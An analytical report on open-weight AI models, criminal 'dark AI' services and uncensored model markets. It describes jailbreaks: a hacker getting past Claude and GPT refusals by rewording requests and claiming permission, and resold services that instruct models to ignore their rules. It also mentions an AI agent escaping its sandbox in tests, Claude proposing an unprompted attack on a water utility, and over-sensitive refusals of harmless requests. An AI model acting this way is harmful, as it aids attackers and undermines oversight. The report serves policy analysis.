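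In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more, but Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. Papadatos says hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. The disagreement is partly about which defenders one has in mind. A software company with its own engineers can find and repair a flaw the same day, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers and then schedule the update.

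Defenders also have alternatives to both Mythos and GLM. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. This weakens Z.ai's claim that small teams depend on open models with Mythos-level ability. It also weakens Anthropic's claim to have kept a rare ability out of the wrong hands, because a skilled attacker could also find those flaws without Mythos.

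### Have criminals used open models for serious attacks?

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that fears about GLM-5.3 went beyond the evidence. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his argument that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, even though its weights had been public for more than a month. Lambert still took the technology seriously. In August, according to a report on the site traeai, he had called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities.

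Lambert's observation was correct, but it was too early for it to be strong evidence. Companies often take months to discover a break-in. Even then they rarely learn which model the attacker used, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. But when criminals misuse Claude or ChatGPT, the developer can notice and publish a report. Public reports will therefore tend to include more attacks with closed models than with open ones, whichever criminals prefer.

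In one well-documented case, a hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models that any customer could use (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). Investigators identified the models only because they obtained the hacker's own files. The hacker gave vague instructions, and the models supplied much of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten breaches of the rules, and the hacker got past each one by rewording the request and claiming to have permission.

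Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle". The case shows that ordinary safeguards on a closed model can fail badly. But the hacker didn't have Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was careful about offering to anyone, so the case is better evidence against selling a capable model to everyone with weak checks than against withholding one.

Criminals were interested in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* found that users of Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within days of its release. They had less reason to worry about being banned, because they could run the model on their own machines. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, emphasizes the privacy this gives them, and argues that a model that can help with every stage of a crime would change the criminal economy more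 than one that is brilliant at a single task. But a security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-made malware seen in real attacks was poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a 24 November report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. In Japan, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the new cases are thought to involve AI.

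On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026).

These reports answer part of Lambert's argument. Criminals now use open models in real attacks, as the British agency says directly. The rise also began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But other things happened at about the same time, including the release of Kimi K3, another strong open model, and the British report gives resold access as an alternative route. The FBI's description, "AI-enabled", fits closed models as well as open ones. None of this ties a particular serious attack to GLM-5.3.

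The British agency also found that the attacks were of familiar kinds, though faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, most of the attackers needed only a model that would keep trying known methods against many targets, rather than one that could discover unknown flaws in a browser.

Open models are particularly suited to that because they cost so little to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

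Withholding Mythos Preview could do little about attacks like these. Anthropic was trying to delay rarer, more damaging attacks, which use exploits no defender has seen.

### Vetted access as a middle way

Uren's case also illustrates why it is hard to stop criminal hacking with filters alone, because an authorised tester and a criminal may send a model the same request. With vetted access, the developer checks the person instead of the request, and can still monitor an approved organisation and close its account.

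Anthropic has used this approach in two ways. It chose the participants for Project Glasswing itself, while organisations can apply for the later Mythos models. OpenAI has a similar line of models for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI had just made an earlier version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that this model beat Mythos 5 on key tests. The American labs could therefore relax refusals for defenders without publishing any weights.

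This deals with Z.ai's objection only if small defenders can get access. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no company, no security certificate and no time to fill in forms. A team responding to a break-in needs help at once, as Hugging Face did. The June licence order also showed that a defender who relies on a closed model can lose it overnight through no fault of its own. A defender who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever Z.ai or either government decides.

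Making the scheme easier to join also makes it riskier, because every approved organisation has staff who could misuse the model and accounts that a criminal could steal. A developer can reduce these risks by offering full access only for certain tasks or by watching new customers more closely, but the risk will still be higher with thousands of small defenders than it was with a few dozen organisations.

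Z.ai's trusted access programme could restrict who used the sensitive functions only while Z.ai kept the model's weights private. Once anyone could download the model and remove its refusals, criminals no longer needed to apply for access.

Vetted access is still worthwhile for labs that keep their weights private, even when open models are available. When the open model GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, approved defenders could already move to a better model. If the labs keep improving their models, vetted defenders can stay several months ahead of anyone who relies on open weights. Defenders without vetted access get the same models as criminals, at the same time.

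### How much time withholding bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of a model with roughly the same ability about 20 weeks later, at the end of August. Two of those weeks came from Z.ai's own delay. The next gap was similar. Mythos 5 appeared in June, and in early November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in AISI's simulated attacks.

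Other measurements of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models give a wider range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, gives the longest estimate for GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
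| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The answer depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attack also tests whether the model can keep to a plan, and AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. AISI treats the seven-month estimate as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

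The gap can also close in jumps. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench in June, and Kimi K3 later scored 32% in CAISI's testing. GLM-5.3 then reached 61.1%, although differences in scoring may account for part of that rise. A lab that withholds a model therefore can't tell defenders how long they have.

We also can't be sure how much of the delay was due to Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have tried to use it straight away, but only through Anthropic's filters and account checks. American officials accuse the Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models. If that's true, the labs could have collected more outputs from a model on general sale, and might have caught up sooner. But Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's hacking skill to its own training exercises, which it could have run whatever Anthropic did.

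Defenders used the head start to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose a Glasswing participant found a flaw in hospital software six weeks after the programme began, and the maker published a patch four weeks later. A hospital that installed the patch within a month would have been protected from that flaw by week 14, but one that updates its systems twice a year might have remained exposed until week 30 or later, at least ten weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

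The patch can make things worse for that second hospital, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures how well a model can use this kind of clue by giving it both the vulnerable program and its patch. In April Chmura already expected more attacks on publicly known flaws that many users hadn't yet repaired. The 20 weeks did little for such users unless someone also helped them install the patches.

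## What is sold on the market for harmful models, and to whom?

Most products advertised as "dark AI" are access to an ordinary model that somebody else built. Some sellers offer stolen accounts, some pass requests to a mainstream model with instructions to ignore its rules, and others run open-weight models without refusals. Each paid service seems to have a few thousand customers at most, and many of those customers are probably beginners. Free models with refusals removed circulate much more widely, among lawful users as well as criminals. Tools that make sexual images of real people also reach ordinary consumers.

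Security companies supply most of the figures on this market. They watch criminal forums and can buy a subscription to see what the model does, but they also sell protection against the threats they describe. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), for example, gives readers six months to prepare and credits ThreatDown's own product with catching malware that almost no other product detected. Security companies' findings are more convincing when they make the threat look smaller, as several below do.

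### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT, the first of these services to become well known, opened in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT. Its seller advertised that it would write scam emails and malware without refusing. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, it ran on an open-weight model from EleutherAI, the research group that later helped test data filtering. EleutherAI's models at that time simply predicted text and had no refusal training, so the seller had little refusal behavior to remove.

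WormGPT's creator later claimed to have more than 200 customers. Big Think reports that they paid €500 or more a month and that some paid €5,000 for a private installation. The monthly figure looks too high and may have been an annual price, since The Record gives €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year, as the typical price of WormGPT's successors. At €60 to €100 each, 200 customers would have brought in €12,000 to €20,000 a month.

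The service lasted only a few months. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, the creator closed it after the security journalist Brian Krebs revealed who ran it, citing the bad publicity. Prosecutors never charged the creator, and nobody knows how much damage the customers did.

FraudGPT appeared a month after WormGPT and reportedly gained over 3,000 subscribers. Other sellers used the WormGPT name for their own services after the original shut down. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of these services. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Both sellers had added standing instructions that told the model to ignore its rules. xAI could look for such instructions and cut off the account, but Mistral AI cannot do this to a seller who runs Mixtral privately.

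Academic research also suggests that sellers rarely build their own models. *Malla*, a 2024 study of 212 criminal services that used language models, found only eight underlying models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes uncensored open-weight models as an increasingly common basis for malicious services. The typical seller, then, is someone who takes a capable model, usually one that already has refusals, and works around them, not a developer who wanted to train refusals and didn't know how.

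### Stolen accounts and computing power

The simplest product is a stolen login. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that illegal access to AI models and computing power was fast becoming one of the most sought-after goods on the criminal market. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, cites Google's finding that sellers offered access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. That discount would cut the price of a top ChatGPT or Claude subscription from $200 a month to $6, though the usual discount may be much smaller.

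Labs watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts, so some sellers promise a free replacement if a login stops working. Other groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense, much as criminals hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says a company that has just adopted AI may not find a sudden jump in its computing use suspicious.

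Someone who buys a stolen account, such as a Claude login, faces the same refusals and filters as the rightful owner, but pays less and is harder to identify. If the provider bans the account, the rightful owner loses it. Low prices matter most to attackers who send a model huge numbers of requests. Hultquist, whose employer sells security services, argues that these attackers gain an economic advantage because defenders have to pay full price for the same tools.

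### A mainstream model under another name

Kriminal adds a sales website and a persona to other companies' models. It advertises "no filters, no guardrails" and denies that it is a jailbreak of someone else's model. ThreatDown found a list of suppliers in the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* identifies Grok as the main model, with Llama and a Mistral model for specialised jobs.

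Kriminal's subscriptions range from a free tier to $99 a month, and customers can also pay 10 cents a message. The most expensive tier adds four characters, each with a speciality such as following money or creating false identities. Kriminal also sells dossiers compiled from public information for 55 to 90 cents each and traces cryptocurrency payments for 12 cents.

The evidence that Kriminal uses Grok is fairly strong. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the code names Grok and that the chatbot identified itself as Grok when researchers asked it to drop its persona. The code also lists Claude, but the chatbot didn't confirm this, and it is unclear how Kriminal would get access. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) adds that reselling Grok's answers breaks the model's terms of use.

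Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these numbers, but even if they are right, they come to about eight messages per user, which sounds more like curious visitors than working criminals. At 10 cents each, all the messages would be worth about $1,840.

ThreatDown's July report sorts most criminal AI into jailbreaks of mainstream models, resold access, and scams whose sellers take the money and disappear. It calls custom-trained criminal models "vanishingly rare". Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* similarly found that by the end of 2025 the market was consolidating around lasting jailbreak services. Both companies would have a more frightening story to tell if criminals were training their own models, so their agreement on this point is more credible.

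### Inside a leaked service

Outsiders can usually see only a service's advertising and what it gives a test customer. But one service's source code leaked, and the Russian security company Positive Technologies examined it with ITMO University's AI Talent Hub. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 people had registered for the service and about 200 had paid.

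Buyers were paying for an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral. It had standing instructions to play the part of an AI without restrictions, and it based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity. The advertising had promised two functions that would have been useful to a hacker, but neither existed. One was automatic port scanning, which looks for network services an attacker might be able to reach, and the other was the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their own code to avoid detection.

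Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that experts think buyers of AI hacking services overpay for "ordinary safe models". The advertisement described a service that could examine a company's network and write a virus that antivirus software would miss, but the model actually sold could do things like explain what port scanning is, while presenting itself as dangerous. Telling a model to act as if it had no restrictions doesn't remove its refusals, so some customers may have paid for a model that still turned them down.

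Sellers on underground sites charge $60 to $700 for general-purpose models disguised in this way. If each of the 200 customers made one payment in that range, the service brought in between $12,000 and $140,000. The seller had few costs, because the model and the articles were free to download.

This is better evidence than we have for most paid services, because the analysts could compare the advertising with the code. But it covers only one service, and an operator careless enough to lose the source code may be worse than average in other ways too. Still, the gap between registered and paying users is a good reason to distrust the numbers other sellers give. If Kriminal's 2,300 "active users" paid at the same rate, it would have about 115 customers.

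The same researchers also collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. In five of them, the model acted with little or no human direction. Not all five were crimes, since they included lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which an AI agent escaped its sandbox and compromised real systems.

### Why buyers get cheated

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how bad products can drive out good ones when sellers know the quality and buyers don't. His argument applies at least as well to criminal AI.

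Suppose, with invented figures, that a working tool is worth $200 a month to a criminal and costs the seller $120 to provide. A fake is worth nothing and costs $5. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the most they should pay is

price = q × $200

where q is the share of tools that work. If half of them work, buyers will pay up to $100. That is less than the $120 a working tool costs, so the sellers of working tools lose money and leave, while the sellers of fakes make $95 a month from each customer. As the working tools disappear, q falls and buyers should offer even less. In this example, working tools survive only if they make up at least 60% of the market.

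Legal markets limit the sale of fakes through refunds, reviews, brands and courts. A criminal who buys a fake can't sue, and if the payment was in cryptocurrency, no bank will reverse it. Forums have reputation scores and ways to settle disputes, but a seller can return under another name. Brands help little because anyone can call a product WormGPT.

The most likely buyers are beginners, who are also the least able to judge what they are buying. They can't tell whether plausible code would work, so a free trial doesn't help them much. Experienced hackers can check whether a piece of malware works, but they have less need of a chatbot to write it.

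This problem is smaller for stolen accounts, since a buyer can log in and quickly see whether the account gives access to Claude. The buyer can't check how long the account will last, but the sellers' promise of a replacement covers that risk.

### Renting a model without refusals

Other sellers offer open-weight models that run on servers the seller controls or rents. One seller began advertising Luciferus on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026, and Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* drew attention to it the following month. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT*, reports that the forum advertisement listed three subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month. The service's website listed them under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. The forum seller would set up a private model trained on the buyer's data for an extra charge.

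The seller of Luciferus claimed it was a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos, a security company, couldn't confirm this and guessed, with low confidence, that it was based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control another computer remotely, and it supplied code with an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code, so the test is much stronger evidence that the service accepts criminal requests than that it handles them well.

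If Luciferus does run on Qwen, it has a commercial advantage over Kriminal, which xAI could cut off.

Prices can be much lower. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes a service that the security company Trellix found in August 2026, and *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026) gives its price as $8 a month. Some sellers also advertise functions that a model lacks on its own, which could justify a subscription if they really exist. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* lists connections to programs that send email, scan websites for weaknesses and check whether stolen card numbers work.

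| Product | Advertised price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT's successors | €60–100 a month | A chatbot, based on Grok or Mixtral in the two cases Cato examined |
| Stolen account | Up to 97% off | A closed model with its usual safeguards |
| Kriminal | Free to $99 a month | Mainly Grok, with instructions to ignore its rules |
| Disguised general-purpose model | $60–700 | In the leaked service, a Mistral model and public articles |
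| GhostGPT | $50 a week | A chatbot for criminals |
| Luciferus | $22–75 a month | A hosted model, possibly Qwen |
| MessiahGPT | $8 a month | A chatbot that promises ransomware and phishing kits |
| Stripped model | Free | Weights to run on one's own machine |

Abliteration, a legal American startup in Palo Alto, sells a similar product. It runs a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company offers it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. A spokesperson said its models still refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

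In October, Abliteration added a cheaper service based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, intended for "product owners and defenders". Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, recalls an earlier TechCrunch test in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might have a lawful reason to request the password-stealing code, but it is harder to think of a lawful reason for any of the intended customers to request help with the pathogen.

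### Free models on Hugging Face

Paid services compete with many free models. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them "abliterated", "uncensored" or something similar. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The number of new ones per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026, then fell to 611 in June. About two-thirds of the total appeared in those twelve months. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that many were still available in November, although the platform bans models meant for attacks and had removed one.

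An academic paper from the previous year, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), reported a higher count of 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face. The difference doesn't mean that the number has since fallen, because the paper used a much longer list of search terms, including "role-play" and "unlock". Both counts depend on what publishers call their models, so they can include a model that still refuses many requests and miss one whose refusals have been removed but whose name doesn't show it.

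The study also tested some of the models on requests for criminal instructions, election disinformation and ways around regulations. The modified models complied with an average of 74.1% of these requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. These rates don't measure the quality of the answers, which may well have been better from the larger models.

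The figure of 22 million is for downloads from Hugging Face, not users. A developer whose rented server fetches a fresh copy every night adds 30 downloads a month, while an inference provider can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. In the academic study, the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads.

Although many models are free, paid services plausibly attract people who want a model too large to run themselves and people who don't know what they could get for free. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and many beginners would rather open a website than install anything. ThreatDown argues that a criminal who compares GhostGPT at $50 a week with a free model that keeps no records elsewhere "has an easy decision". That is probably true of someone with a good computer and some experience. More than half of the models in the academic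 study came in a format designed for home computers.

### Sexual images of real people

The demand for sexual images is much greater. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, reports that Grok was receiving nearly 6,700 requests an hour for images that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" (making a clothed person appear naked). At that rate, Grok would receive more requests in three hours than the 18,400 messages Kriminal claims in total. Some of the images may have shown invented people, so the figure isn't a count of victims.

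People made these requests to Grok, a mainstream closed model, without needing a criminal forum. Keeping the model closed gives xAI control over it, but that control protects people only if xAI uses it.

Open-weight image models create the same problem with no single company in charge. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven of them would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3% of the tools in the wider investigation had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The investigation also found a risk to minors, according to an AFP report carried by ABC Color (*Hugging Face bajo la lupa*, 2026).

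Fraud is less of an obstacle with images, because customers can judge the results themselves. A person who can't tell working malware from nonsense can easily see whether an image is convincing. Making the image already harms the person it shows, so the user doesn't have to break into anything afterwards.

### Lawful reasons to want fewer refusals

Security testers need working examples of attacks, and researchers who study refusals need models that don't refuse for comparison. Hugging Face used an open model when safeguards on American models blocked its investigation of a break-in. Writers of dark fiction may want a model that writes villains without interrupting the story with objections.

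Nobody knows how large this lawful demand is. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals believes most of it comes from legitimate research. The developer has an obvious interest in saying so and can't know what everyone does with the models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that the models help professionals investigate weaknesses but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks.

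Some of the demand exists because labs' safeguards mistakenly block harmless requests. Wright reports that Abliteration seems to be targeting developers who found mainstream safeguards too sensitive, particularly Fable 5's. A biologist whose harmless question triggers a filter has a reason to look for another model, and the most permissive ones are free. If labs shared what they know about calibrating refusals, more models could answer legitimate questions while refusing harmful ones, and fewer lawful users would want a model with its refusals removed. Secrecy about refusal methods therefore plausibly adds to the demand, but only to a limited extent, because criminals would want such models anyway.

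Andy Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction in 2024, favours letting users customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A novelist, for example, could allow violent scenes but keep the refusals about poisons. Honest users would then have less reason to remove the other safeguards.

### What harm has followed

Investigators have direct evidence that attackers use models without refusals. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of attackers' use of AI, describes an attacker who gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. More often, the attackers in the analysis got a model with safeguards to comply by telling it they had permission.

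Attackers have used mainstream models in some of the most serious cases. In early 2026 an attacker with no experience of industrial control systems used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. According to ThreatDown, Claude identified, without being asked, a system that controlled equipment at a water utility in Monterrey and recommended attacking it. The attempt to break in failed. The attacker already had access to capable models, so a subscription to something like Luciferus probably wouldn't have helped.

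During the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, British officials saw attackers using both cheap open models and resold access to other models. The evidence doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how much crime the paid "dark AI" services have caused, though a service that only repeats public articles may have caused very little.

The most useful figure on terrorism is Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 plots or attacks involving AI. That involvement can range from asking a chatbot for general information to getting help that made an attack possible. The count also doesn't show how many of the plotters used a stripped model. Some may have used an ordinary chatbot, since ordinary models also gave usable help in the organisation's own tests.

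## Does the comparison with the open web and the dark web hold?

The comparison mostly fails because most unguarded AI is on public websites, and labs' secrecy about refusal training seems to account for very little of it. Like some dark web sellers, sellers of criminal AI take cryptocurrency and often cheat their customers. Pirated software is a closer, though still imperfect, comparison for models stripped of their refusal training.

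People who compare unguarded AI to the dark web may mean that models without safeguards form a hidden market beyond the reach of regulation, or that labs create this market by keeping their safety methods proprietary. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a hidden market can form for other reasons.

### What the dark web is

The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only through special software that hides who runs the sites and who visits them. The best-known is Tor, whose developers call these sites onion services. The Tor Project's *onion services* entry lists "location hiding" among their advantages.

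Tor sends traffic between a visitor and a site through a chain of relays. According to *The Dark Web: The Land of Hidden Services* from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, no relay knows the whole route, and each link has its own encryption. Police who find an illegal onion site therefore don't know which company hosts it, so they can't just ask that company who pays for it.

The deep web is much larger than the dark web. It includes everything that search engines don't list, such as private email and company databases, and most of it is ordinary.

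### Concealment and payment

Some criminal AI is on the dark web. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes an uncensored chatbot that researchers identified there in 2025. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched nine underground markets and forums, five of them reachable only through Tor. Among 13,353 listings they found 25 for criminal AI services, on three forums and two of the Tor markets.

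The same team found far more on public websites. Poe and FlowGPT let anyone publish a chatbot built on an existing model, and 198 of the chatbots there produced malicious code, scam emails or scam web pages. The malicious ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers reported the malicious chatbots to both platforms in late 2023, but 150 of the 198 were still available in March 2024.

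Kriminal, the service built mainly on Grok, also operates openly. Todd points out that it appears in Google's search results and has a public price list. A service that was hard to find would lose the beginners who make up much of this market.

Stripped models are just as visible. After American lawmakers watched a demonstration of them in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said he was frightened by how available they were on "kind of the black market". NPR corrected him, noting that people download these models from Hugging Face and the tools for making them from GitHub, neither of which is a black market.

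Users of stripped models have privacy without needing Tor. Someone who downloads a model can run it without an internet connection, so no company sees the requests. This hides the user better than the dark web does, because there is no site to visit and no seller who might keep records.

The descriptive claim holds up better on payment, at least for paid services. Lin, Liao and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses that belonged to WormGPT and found 84 payments, worth $28,325, between July and September 2023. That is well short of the 200 customers its creator claimed, though the seller may have used other addresses. The total is also tiny compared with the roughly $2 billion in Bitcoin that 31 dark web markets received between 2011 and 2019. Most people who use stripped models pay nothing for them.

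### Trust between strangers

Dark web markets have developed ways for strangers to trade. A third party usually holds the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Buyers also leave reviews, so a seller with a good record has a reputation to protect. These safeguards aren't foolproof, since the people who run a market sometimes disappear with all the money.

AI sellers often have their own websites and take payment directly, so the buyer lacks even this protection. Lin, Liao and colleagues obtained seven services by paying for them. They received nothing after paying for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, even though the sellers had promised to email access automatically. Another seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.

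Escrow might not help much anyway. A buyer can tell at once whether a parcel has arrived, but may need weeks to find out whether a chatbot's code works, and by then the seller has the money. The problem is smaller on Hugging Face, where a user can try a free model, discard it and download another, and where well-known publishers have reputations to protect.

### What happens when a market closes

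Closing a dark web market usually moves the trade elsewhere. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) used Bitcoin records to study 24 closures between 2011 and 2019. Nine were police raids, twelve were exit scams, in which administrators stole their users' money, and three were voluntary. Total trade across the markets fell after a closure but recovered in nine days on average (median three).

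Five days after a market closed, 85% of the regular users who would normally have returned were trading on another one. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, typically the one with the most trade. Those who moved had traded about ten times as much as those who didn't (a median of $3,883 against $387), so closures mainly drove away small customers.

*Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) found similar signs in forum posts from 2017. After two large markets closed, first AlphaBay and then Hansa, activity on forums about a third, Dream Market, peaked within a week.

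Drug buyers gather on one market because the sellers are there. A chatbot's customers need only a working model, not other customers, so research on paid DDoS services is probably a better guide to what would happen if police closed a service like Kriminal. DDoS services flood a website or home connection with traffic to knock it offline. They cost as little as a few dollars a month, and many of their customers are teenagers with few technical skills.

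*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after police seized 49 of these services' web addresses in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. Over half of the first batch came back, with a median delay of one day, and all of the second batch did, with a median delay of two. But the new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first round and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most.

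A paid AI service would probably recover much the same way if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers. A service that depends on someone else's closed model is more fragile. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the nine services that Lin, Liao and colleagues had sampled stopped working. By March, only four of the nine were still running.

Stripped models are harder to remove than either kind of service because other people copy them, and deleting an original leaves its copies in place. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. But three accounts had published 52% of the copies, so the supply may be less robust than the total suggests. Hugging Face no longer has the models from one of those accounts. 10a Labs state that further copies survive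 elsewhere, but they didn't measure how many because their data collection ended before the removal.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the platform Civitai banned image models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This looks like the migration after a dark web closure, except that the models moved from one public website to another.

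### Is a black market inevitable?

The forum essay that predicted a black market for language models in 2025 is right that nobody can recall, control or reliably trace a capable open-weight model once its developer has released it. The writer concludes from this, and from existing illicit trades, that a black market in stripped models is inevitable.

In a weak sense, the prediction had come true before the essay appeared, because criminals were already buying chatbots in 2023. But the essay predicts a market for the models themselves, which doesn't follow from its premise. A permanently available file is hard to ban, but it is also hard to sell because, unlike a gun, it can be copied by anyone for almost nothing.

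A seller who competes with a free copy of a model can charge only for what that copy lacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal could rent a suitable server for $40 a month and would pay $20 to avoid setting it up. A seller who offers the same model ready to use can charge at most $60. If a suitable server becomes available for $10, the limit falls to $30. The seller is in the business of hosting and can't charge for the model itself.

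The essay's prediction is even less convincing given the user it considers most dangerous, someone with real technical skill but without a government's computing power. Such a person has little need for a seller. The essay is more convincing about models tuned for a particular crime, since a seller could keep those private and charge for them.

So far, most people who want a stripped model can get one legally and for free, and black markets do poorly under those conditions. A black market would become more likely if public websites stopped hosting these models. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR of plans to keep the tool available if that happens.

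### Where unguarded AI comes from

The causal claim depends on how models end up without working refusals. There are three main ways, and publishing refusal methods would affect them differently.

| Source of unguarded AI | What publishing refusal methods could change |
|---|---|
| Models never trained to refuse | A developer who wanted refusals but lacked the method could add them |
| Stripped models | Almost nothing, since the developer already trained refusals and someone removed them |
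| Closed models that users bypass or reach through stolen accounts | A weaker lab might resist some bypasses better, but stolen accounts would still work |

Publication could therefore directly shrink only the supply of models never trained to refuse. This supply is large by one measure. In 2025, Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular accounted for about 85 million downloads, or 47%, and none of them was a stripped model. Most were early text predictors from EleutherAI, the first small models from Mistral AI, or models that other developers had built on these.

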